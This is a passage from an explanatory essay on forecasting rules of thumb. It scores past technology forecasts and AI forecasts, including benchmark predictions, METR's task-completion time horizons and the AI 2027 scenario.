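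The logarithmic score gives "never" an infinite penalty if the event happens, because −ln(q) grows towards infinity as q approaches zero. A forecaster who said "one in a million" every year would have a total of about 13.8 after the 50 years, still much worse than 4.9. But the score can't distinguish someone who says "never" about a thousand things and is wrong once from someone who is wrong every time, because both get an infinite total. Until the event happens, "never" has the best total on this score too.

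Neither score is useful for judging forecasts of an event that nobody would survive. As with Yudkowsky's turkey, the forecast that it won't happen will have been correct every time anyone checks.

### When a small chance is worth acting on

A forecast can be right 98 percent of the time and still guide action badly. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a year and fully prevents a loss of 100 that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The precaution is worth taking, because the expected loss without it is 0.02 × 100 = 2 a year. Over 50 years in which the loss would happen once, someone who always takes the precaution pays 50, while someone who trusts "it won't happen this year" loses 100, despite being right in 49 of those years. As with the government's safety programme in the earlier example, the decision depends on whether the yearly chance is above a threshold, here 1 percent, and knowing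 that the loss probably won't happen isn't enough to tell.

Whether an accuracy rate is good enough also depends on how often someone makes the judgement. One of Mowshowitz's readers, a former lifeguard who checked the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, estimated that someone was drowning in about one in 100,000 checks. A lifeguard who was right in 99.9 percent of checks could still let people drown.

Acting on every small chance also causes losses. If the precaution prevents only half the loss, it saves 1 a year and costs 1, so it brings no net gain. Alexander also described a port weatherman who never warned of hurricanes, and Mowshowitz defends the weatherman. Other forecasters' warnings kept ships in harbour, and if a warning meant only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, sailing may have been the right decision. Mowshowitz thinks the calculation is very different for dangers that could kill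 everyone, such as an engineered plague or unsafe artificial general intelligence.

People can also invent threats. Suppose a town hears 100 warnings a year, and heeding each one costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. If every threat has a 2 percent chance of happening, heeding them all costs 100 and saves 200 on average. If only ten of the threats are real, each with the same 2 percent chance, heeding all 100 warnings still costs 100 but saves only 20 on average.

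The problem gets worse if the town responds to the size of the claimed loss. Someone whose threat has one chance in a million of being real can claim a loss of a billion, which makes the expected loss 1,000. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and keeps raising the threatened harm until paying seems rational. One defence is to trust a claim less the bigger it is. If the town gives a claimed loss of L a probability of 0.5/L, the expected loss is 0.5 however large L is, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But a town that applied this rule to every warning would also ignore true warnings of very large disasters, so it still has to examine the evidence for each one.

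Checking for the threat is often the cheapest option. Suppose that in the first example a check costs 0.1 a year and always shows in time whether the loss is coming. Checking every year and paying for the precaution only when necessary costs 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.12 a year on average, compared with 1 for always taking the precaution and 2 for never taking it. Alexander's guard gave up this advantage when he stopped investigating noises. If the check catches only half of the real threats, however, the average cost is 1.11, slightly worse than always taking the precaution. Mowshowitz suggests that the queen test her volcanologists' checks by having someone occasionally dump strange-smelling material beside the volcano and seeing who reports it.

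## How rules of thumb have performed on past technologies

Several researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true, though nobody tests technology forecasters the way Mowshowitz would have the queen test her volcanologists. Most scored people or lists of predictions, and few recorded which rule or method produced each prediction.

### Four counts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on course to. Experts in the specific subject did no better than anyone else, and general technical expertise helped slightly, if at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

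Wise compared kinds of forecaster and kinds of prediction, and one of his comparisons bears on the rule of thumb that things will stay much as they are. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of a continuing status quo and predictions of change. This isn't quite a test of the rule, because people probably predict "no change" mainly where somebody else expects change.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, evaluated the 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in *The Year 2000* (1967) as very likely by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed. The test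 was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven experts rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3 ("not yet"), for an average of 2.125.

The judges passed about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts in computing and communication, but less than about half in every other field. They were most impressed by forecasts such as pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least impressed by human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computing did well because people in 1967 could already see its capabilities rising and its costs falling. If so, the computing forecasts were a success for trend extrapolation, but Albright proposed this explanation after seeing the scores and did not directly test how Kahn and Wiener had arrived at each forecast.

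Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or chances of between 17 and 83 percent. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83 percent, and at least 83 of those 100 forecasts should have come true.

Military forecasts did much better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an Army project, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1. A technology scored 1 if, in any technologically developed country, it had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average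 score was 0.76. Information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

The scientists made these judgements two years before the deadline, so some of the failed forecasts may have come true later. The forecasts also could not all have been right, because some contradicted each other. One put a laser on a combat aircraft, while another said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry laser weapons. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare their five sources, so the study can't show whether O'Hanlon, a defence analyst who worked from the underlying science, did better than the novelist.

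Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) came closest to comparing methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They examined nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts that drew on experts predicted the most events that later happened. However, "quantitative methods" is a broader category than rules of thumb. Forecasters are also more likely to extrapolate where good records exist, so some of the advantage may come from the subjects of the forecasts.

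Kott and Perconti report that only 14 percent of the forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more in Fye and colleagues' study succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter ones. These rates are not directly comparable with Kott and Perconti's own figure of 0.76, because the two studies used different criteria for success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would pass only if the event happened between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, including a weapon that had arrived in 1998. Forecasters can evidently predict fairly well what will exist, even if they are poor at predicting when it will arrive.

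Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This counts against a blanket correction such as "add ten years to enthusiasts' forecasts", but it doesn't refute Amara's law, because short-range forecasts that were too early could have balanced long-range ones that were too late.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a track record for people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for getting it right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered about a third of the writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions it could find and had contractors help score them. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) presents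 the results. The table shows those for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, with the percentages in the last column recalculated from the same counts.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, third group left out | Share right, third group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

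In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky uses the higher percentages. He found Asimov impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and not obvious. In 1964, Asimov said that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein looked much worse, with one right and 16 wrong among the predictions the scorers thought difficult, compared with ten right and 11 wrong for Asimov.

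Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but not hopeless. Their predictions were casual, so he expects today's forecasts of transformative AI, which people have worked on for thousands of hours, to deserve more trust. That is plausible, but Kahn and Wiener's list offers little support. It drew on five years of work at a research institute but scored 45 percent, about the same as Asimov and Clarke, although nobody has established which predictions were harder.

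Arb's figures compare three men and can't show which of their habits of reasoning worked.

### Luu's less favourable review

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict later in 2022, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those who had made enough clear predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 percent of the time and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent. One of his business partners had cited the same predictions as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86 percent of the time.

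Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they looked at different people. Luu accepts that the three novelists would score well above the futurists he assessed, even under strict marking. The two also score predictions differently. Karnofsky leaves both ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, whereas Luu leaves out only ambiguous cases and counts near misses as wrong. Arb's counts combine ambiguous cases with near misses, but under Luu's rule each novelist's score would fall somewhere between the last two columns of the table.

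Luu would also throw out some of the hits. Arb's scorers gave full marks to a statement that society "may well" make the fullest use of computers to foster creativity. Luu doesn't count this as a prediction, because it would have been true whatever happened. He also objects to a hit that was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about Kurzweil for another reason, which is how to count the ratings. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52 percent were flatly false, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu pointed out that these figures were based on individual votes, not predictions. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105, or about 3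 percent, rounded to "true", compared with 12 percent of the votes. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle from both ends, so only 32 predictions, or 30 percent, rounded to "false", compared with 52 percent of the votes.

Luu seems clearly right about statements with "may well" in them, since a statement that can't fail shouldn't raise anyone's score. Near misses are harder to judge. Luu's marking is better for someone deciding when to build a factory, who needs to know whether the forecast was right as written. But if a device arrived five years late, the forecast was still useful to someone who only wanted to know whether the field was worth watching. Luu also sees value in scoring near misses, as long as nobody compares the result with a strict score.

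Even under strict marking, a forecaster can score well by making easy predictions. Luu includes the economist Bryan Caplan, who has won all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with rash opinions. We learn little from those wins about what the future will look like. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were also safe, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

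### Which rules did well

Continuing a measured trend has the best record. It is the most likely reason the computing forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list succeeded, and Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods predicted timing best. Farmer and Lafond's tests are stronger evidence than either, because Farmer and Lafond applied one stated rule to every case.

Computing may make the rule look more reliable than it is, though. Vanston notes in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* that Intel and other chip makers used extrapolations of Moore's law to set their research goals. The forecast was therefore partly a target, and firms spent heavily to hit it. The economist John Kay, looking back at 1960s futurology, argued that electronics was exceptional and had misled people about how fast everything else was changing.

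Most of the futurists Luu reviewed also extrapolated, and did badly, some because they had not measured the trend. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the curve since 1950 was roughly straight or flattening. Kurzweil went wrong by assuming an acceleration that wasn't in the data. Extending the worldwide rate would have given a forecast of about three more years of life expectancy per decade.

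In *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler used real figures for the speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, but he invited readers to extend the trend just as it was about to stop. His series also combined trains, aircraft and spacecraft, although hardly anyone travels by spacecraft.

A forecaster can get a trend right and still be wrong about how people will respond to it. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. This fits Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict than technical changes. In *Back to the future again*, Woudhuysen reports a similar result from Steven Schnaars, who estimates in his book *Megamistakes* that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets materialise.

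Forecasting by analogy with a few similar technologies has had some successes, but most of them come from firms' accounts of their own work. In 1993, Vanston's consultancy was asked to forecast sales of high-definition television in the United States. It used the rule that such products reach 1 percent of households about five years after the industry agrees on standards. It expected standards in 1995, so it forecast 1 percent in 2000. Regulators did not approve a standard until December 1996, and five years from then was the end of 2001. Vanston wrote in early 2003 that between 1 and 2 percent of households had a set, so the rule did quite well even though the consultancy was wrong about when standards would arrive. However, a consultancy has little reason to publish its failures, and high-definition television had an obvious precedent in colour television.

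No study has counted how often people were wrong to declare a technology impossible because one design failed, and the evidence against this rule is mostly anecdotal. In 1901, for example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a man would require some new metal or some new force, and the Wright brothers flew two years later without either. By the many-routes argument, the rule is bad because another design may work when one fails. But it isn't safe to assume the opposite, that a technology will arrive because several designs could work. The physicist Gerard O'Neill reasoned that people could have predicted the car before anyone had a petrol engine, because a steam engine would also have worked. He also predicted many space colonies by about 2010, but having several possible designs doesn't help much if nobody wants to pay to build them.

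Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a subject works and that applying one "big idea" to everything doesn't. The second claim agrees with Tetlock's results on hedgehogs. The first is less secure, since Luu chose his successful forecasters, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s, partly because he remembered them as successful, and Wise found no benefit from specific expertise. Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor as chief executive, also knew the industry very well when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

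### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Remembered forecasts are a biased sample, because people keep quoting a book that foresaw the smartphone and forget one that foresaw nothing. Karnofsky reduced this bias by choosing writers who were famous for their fiction, and Arb then scored only their non-fiction. Luu reduced it by starting from someone else's list of notable futurists, but people get onto such lists by being bold and interesting, so the low scores he gave may not apply to quieter forecasters. All these studies also start from predictions that somebody made, so they leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this omission and consider such failures as serious as wrong forecasts, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't expect.

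The judges also know what happened, which makes it easy to read a success into a vague sentence. Luu's best example involves Buckminster Fuller, who popularised the geodesic dome. Fuller predicted an accounting system that would treat wealth as a form of energy, and some people now credit him with predicting Bitcoin because computers use energy to create it. In the full interview, Fuller describes something quite different. Hindsight also affects judgements of difficulty. Arb's scorers had to guess how surprising each prediction would have seemed at the time, and it is hard now to be surprised by a prediction that people would read documents on a telephone.

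The worst problem is that few long-range forecasters made predictions precise enough to score. Karnofsky looked widely for evidence on futurists' records, and Luke Muehlhauser surveyed the subject for Open Philanthropy in 2019. Karnofsky says they mainly found that such records are hard to judge. Most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague. When a source said that a technology might be possible by 2020 if some line of research succeeded, they rewrote the statement as a plain claim that the technology would be available.

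Removing the hedges from forecasts makes them possible to score, but it also discards the forecaster's stated confidence. If a forecaster gave each of 100 inventions a 40 percent chance of arriving and 40 arrived, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but scoring them as plain claims would count 60 of them as wrong.

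## How rules of thumb have performed on AI

Forecasters of AI have left clearer records than most earlier futurists. Since 2021, several research groups have asked people to predict what AI will do, giving numbers, dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to score some of the predictions.

Rules about AI capability, such as "test scores keep rising", predict what the best systems can do. Rules about adoption, such as "new technologies take decades to spread", predict how many people and firms will use those systems and what they will gain. Both can hold at once, because a system can be very good at a kind of work even if few firms have reorganised to use it.

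### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used a platform called Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
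|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The record on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Carelessness doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had found the forecasters' prediction of more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

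The rule "the trend continues" would have been hard to apply to MATH, which was new and had hardly any earlier results. A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested using other new benchmarks as a reference class. The reader's one example was LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Predicting the same jump for MATH would have been almost exactly right. But the reader chose the example after seeing the result, and a fair test would also include the benchmarks on which scores barely moved.

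Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year. He combined trends with a list of changes that might help, such as larger models and better ways of getting them to reason in steps, and estimated how many points each could add on MATH. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the gain was about 18. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell well inside his ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. He still missed an important cause, that developers would train future models on more data as well as making them bigger. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH that year but missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt's results show that a forecaster could combine trends with causes and avoid the previous year's error, though two questions are too few to show that the method is reliable.

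### The 2022 tournament

A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. On the AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

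| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were further off on all four. They may have relied more on the rule that most things change slowly, which usually works well for them.

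The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The two groups' median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Amara's law holds that people overestimate new technology in the short run. Applying it would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts less accurate.

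Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This agrees with the claim that simple rules forecast better than more complicated judgement. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

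That result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. According to the Institute, the procedures did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have been wrong about all four of the AI outcomes above. The tournament also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores can't be used to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

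The Institute's 2026 surveys show experts still tending to underestimate AI progress. Their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming-contest problems, was 14 percent, but AI reached 33 percent. They also forecast the 80 percent time horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 3.4 hours. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes four times out of five. By May a model had reached 3.1 hours. Even at the slowest growth rate in common use, a doubling every six and a half months, the horizon would have passed six hours by December.

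Forecasts in the three rounds were mostly too low, but there were exceptions that call for care before adopting a rule of raising every benchmark forecast. In Steinhardt's second round, his MATH forecast for 2023 was slightly too high. Progress on altered images had also been slower than the crowd expected.

### A scale for measuring AI

Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they cannot rise above 100 percent, and once AI systems approach that limit, researchers move to a harder test and start a new series. In 2021 Karnofsky doubted that any better scale existed. He wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that experts would fiercely dispute any choice of vertical axis for a chart of AI's capabilities. He mentioned that AI might learn to do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, but thought this progression might be confusing to forecast from.

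METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has since built roughly that scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. If several people succeed at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. If there is no reliable time for a task, an expert estimates one. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

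For each model, METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 40 percent chance on a 24-hour task, and its 80 percent horizon is about 1.2 hours. With the same h and β = 1, the 80 percent horizon would be 3 hours.

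The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling has the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has doubled at regular intervals. METR found that this exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. The steps up to this point are formal statistical inference, but people use heuristic induction when they look at the line and assume that it will continue.

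The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an AI can work by itself, as one of its designers explained in a January post for METR (2026), but AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code, as a contractor would be, so an employee who knows the system may need far less time.

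### One rule and three forecasts

METR (2026) published a revised table in January 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The table also gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. A 320-minute horizon that doubles every d days will reach 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes after 365 days.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
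|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three forecasts follow the rule "the trend continues", but the highest is almost five times the lowest because the rule doesn't specify which past years to use. Farmer and Lafond's study of cost records supports using the longest window, since their forecast errors shrank as they used more years. But their result applies to fairly stable trends. Here the shorter windows give faster growth, which could mean that the pace changed around 2024 or, with so few models, could be chance. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

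The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If growth continues at its rate since 2023, the forecast for a year later ranges from 20 to 84 hours, so the starting point matters almost as much as the choice of window.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the January table, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more. On the new set, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, a year of growth would lead to 25 hours at the old rate and 37 hours at the new one.

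In March METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. A term in the calculation had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less. If Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full 20 percent, the three forecasts would have been about 15, 30 and 74 hours. Refitting the trend to the corrected horizons would probably also have made it a little slower.

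Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of this kind on 14 January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if anybody could still measure it.

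### The end of the ruler

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could say little about how high the horizon went, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

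METR's March analysis showed that time-horizon estimates depended heavily on the choice of tasks and curve. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a few public AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

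In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50 percent horizon but almost doubles the 80 percent horizon.

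The task lengths are also rough. When METR published the January table, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. According to METR's later analysis, about 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than estimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

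In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. All three forecasts in the table above are higher than that, so METR could not use those tasks to check them reliably.

### What the longer tasks showed

METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, or the length of task that models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

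If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast of 37 hours came closest. But OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, only about nine months after Opus 4.5, when the three trends would have given roughly 14, 24 and 49 hours. The fastest trend is closest on that date. The long-run trend was too low on either date. The comparison doesn't show which of the other two was more accurate, because "about a week" is a round figure from a second-hand report and METR had changed the tasks again.

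Forty hours is also the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. It is far below the 100 hours she moved to in February, though her forecast was for the best system available at the end of December. Cotra, a careful forecaster, had more than quadrupled her estimate because of one surprising result with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Judged by the November figure, her January estimate was too low and her February estimate was probably too high.

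The update also included open-ended work, on which AI did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers improve AI partly by letting it practise on problems that a computer can mark. Such marking is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where nobody can quickly say what a good answer is. The trend therefore supports forecasts about work that a computer can mark, but extending it to research as a whole requires assuming that judgement will improve too.

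### Signs of a change of pace

Another METR study suggests that the trend may be changing. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unpublished data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

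If they are right, forecasts that extend the older average pace will be too low, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2008: AI is now helping the people who produce the trend.

The evidence has serious gaps. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts the finding but points out that it depends partly on unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 without a lasting change of pace.

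The causes are in dispute too. METR is sure faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's time horizons don't settle the matter. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024, although the two figures come from different tasks.

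### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Not everyone has underestimated AI. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely quickly. They extended METR's trend with a curve steeper than an exponential, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve can reach any task length by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months.

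The group behind *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the forecast pace. Progress has since fallen further behind the scenario on the length of tasks AI can complete. The scenario predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take months, but METR's update puts the best models at about a week. Yet Mowshowitz reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both readings can be right, because one concerns the length of tasks and the other the pace of a laboratory, so whether *AI 2027* looks like a success or a failure depends on the measure used.

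The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, also moved later for the first "weakly general" AI between 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. Over the same period, METR's horizons grew faster than their long-run trend. The two changes can be consistent, because the Metaculus question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including playing an old video game, and better programming may not help much with that.

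The sharpest criticism of the trend comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often their models succeeded at real research tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the models reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His estimates from METR's trend and a general index of capability are 33 and 41 times longer.

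Part of that gap comes from which people METR times. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times faster than METR's programmers, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. On an exponential trend, even a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months, and the rule "the trend continues" would still be useful to forecasters who allowed for the lag.

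Naam denies that the gap is constant. He says OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem for the rule than a constant one, but the evidence covers only four months at one company. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give the models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

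Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most office workers. Its tasks can be marked automatically, involve no other people and seldom penalize mistakes, and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of humans. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and has found that AI does worse on messier ones. Witkin's objection is strong against reading "a working week" as a week of someone's job. It is weaker against the narrower forecast that AI will complete longer tasks of this kind next year than this year, which has been correct every year so far.

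### Electricity as a guide to adoption

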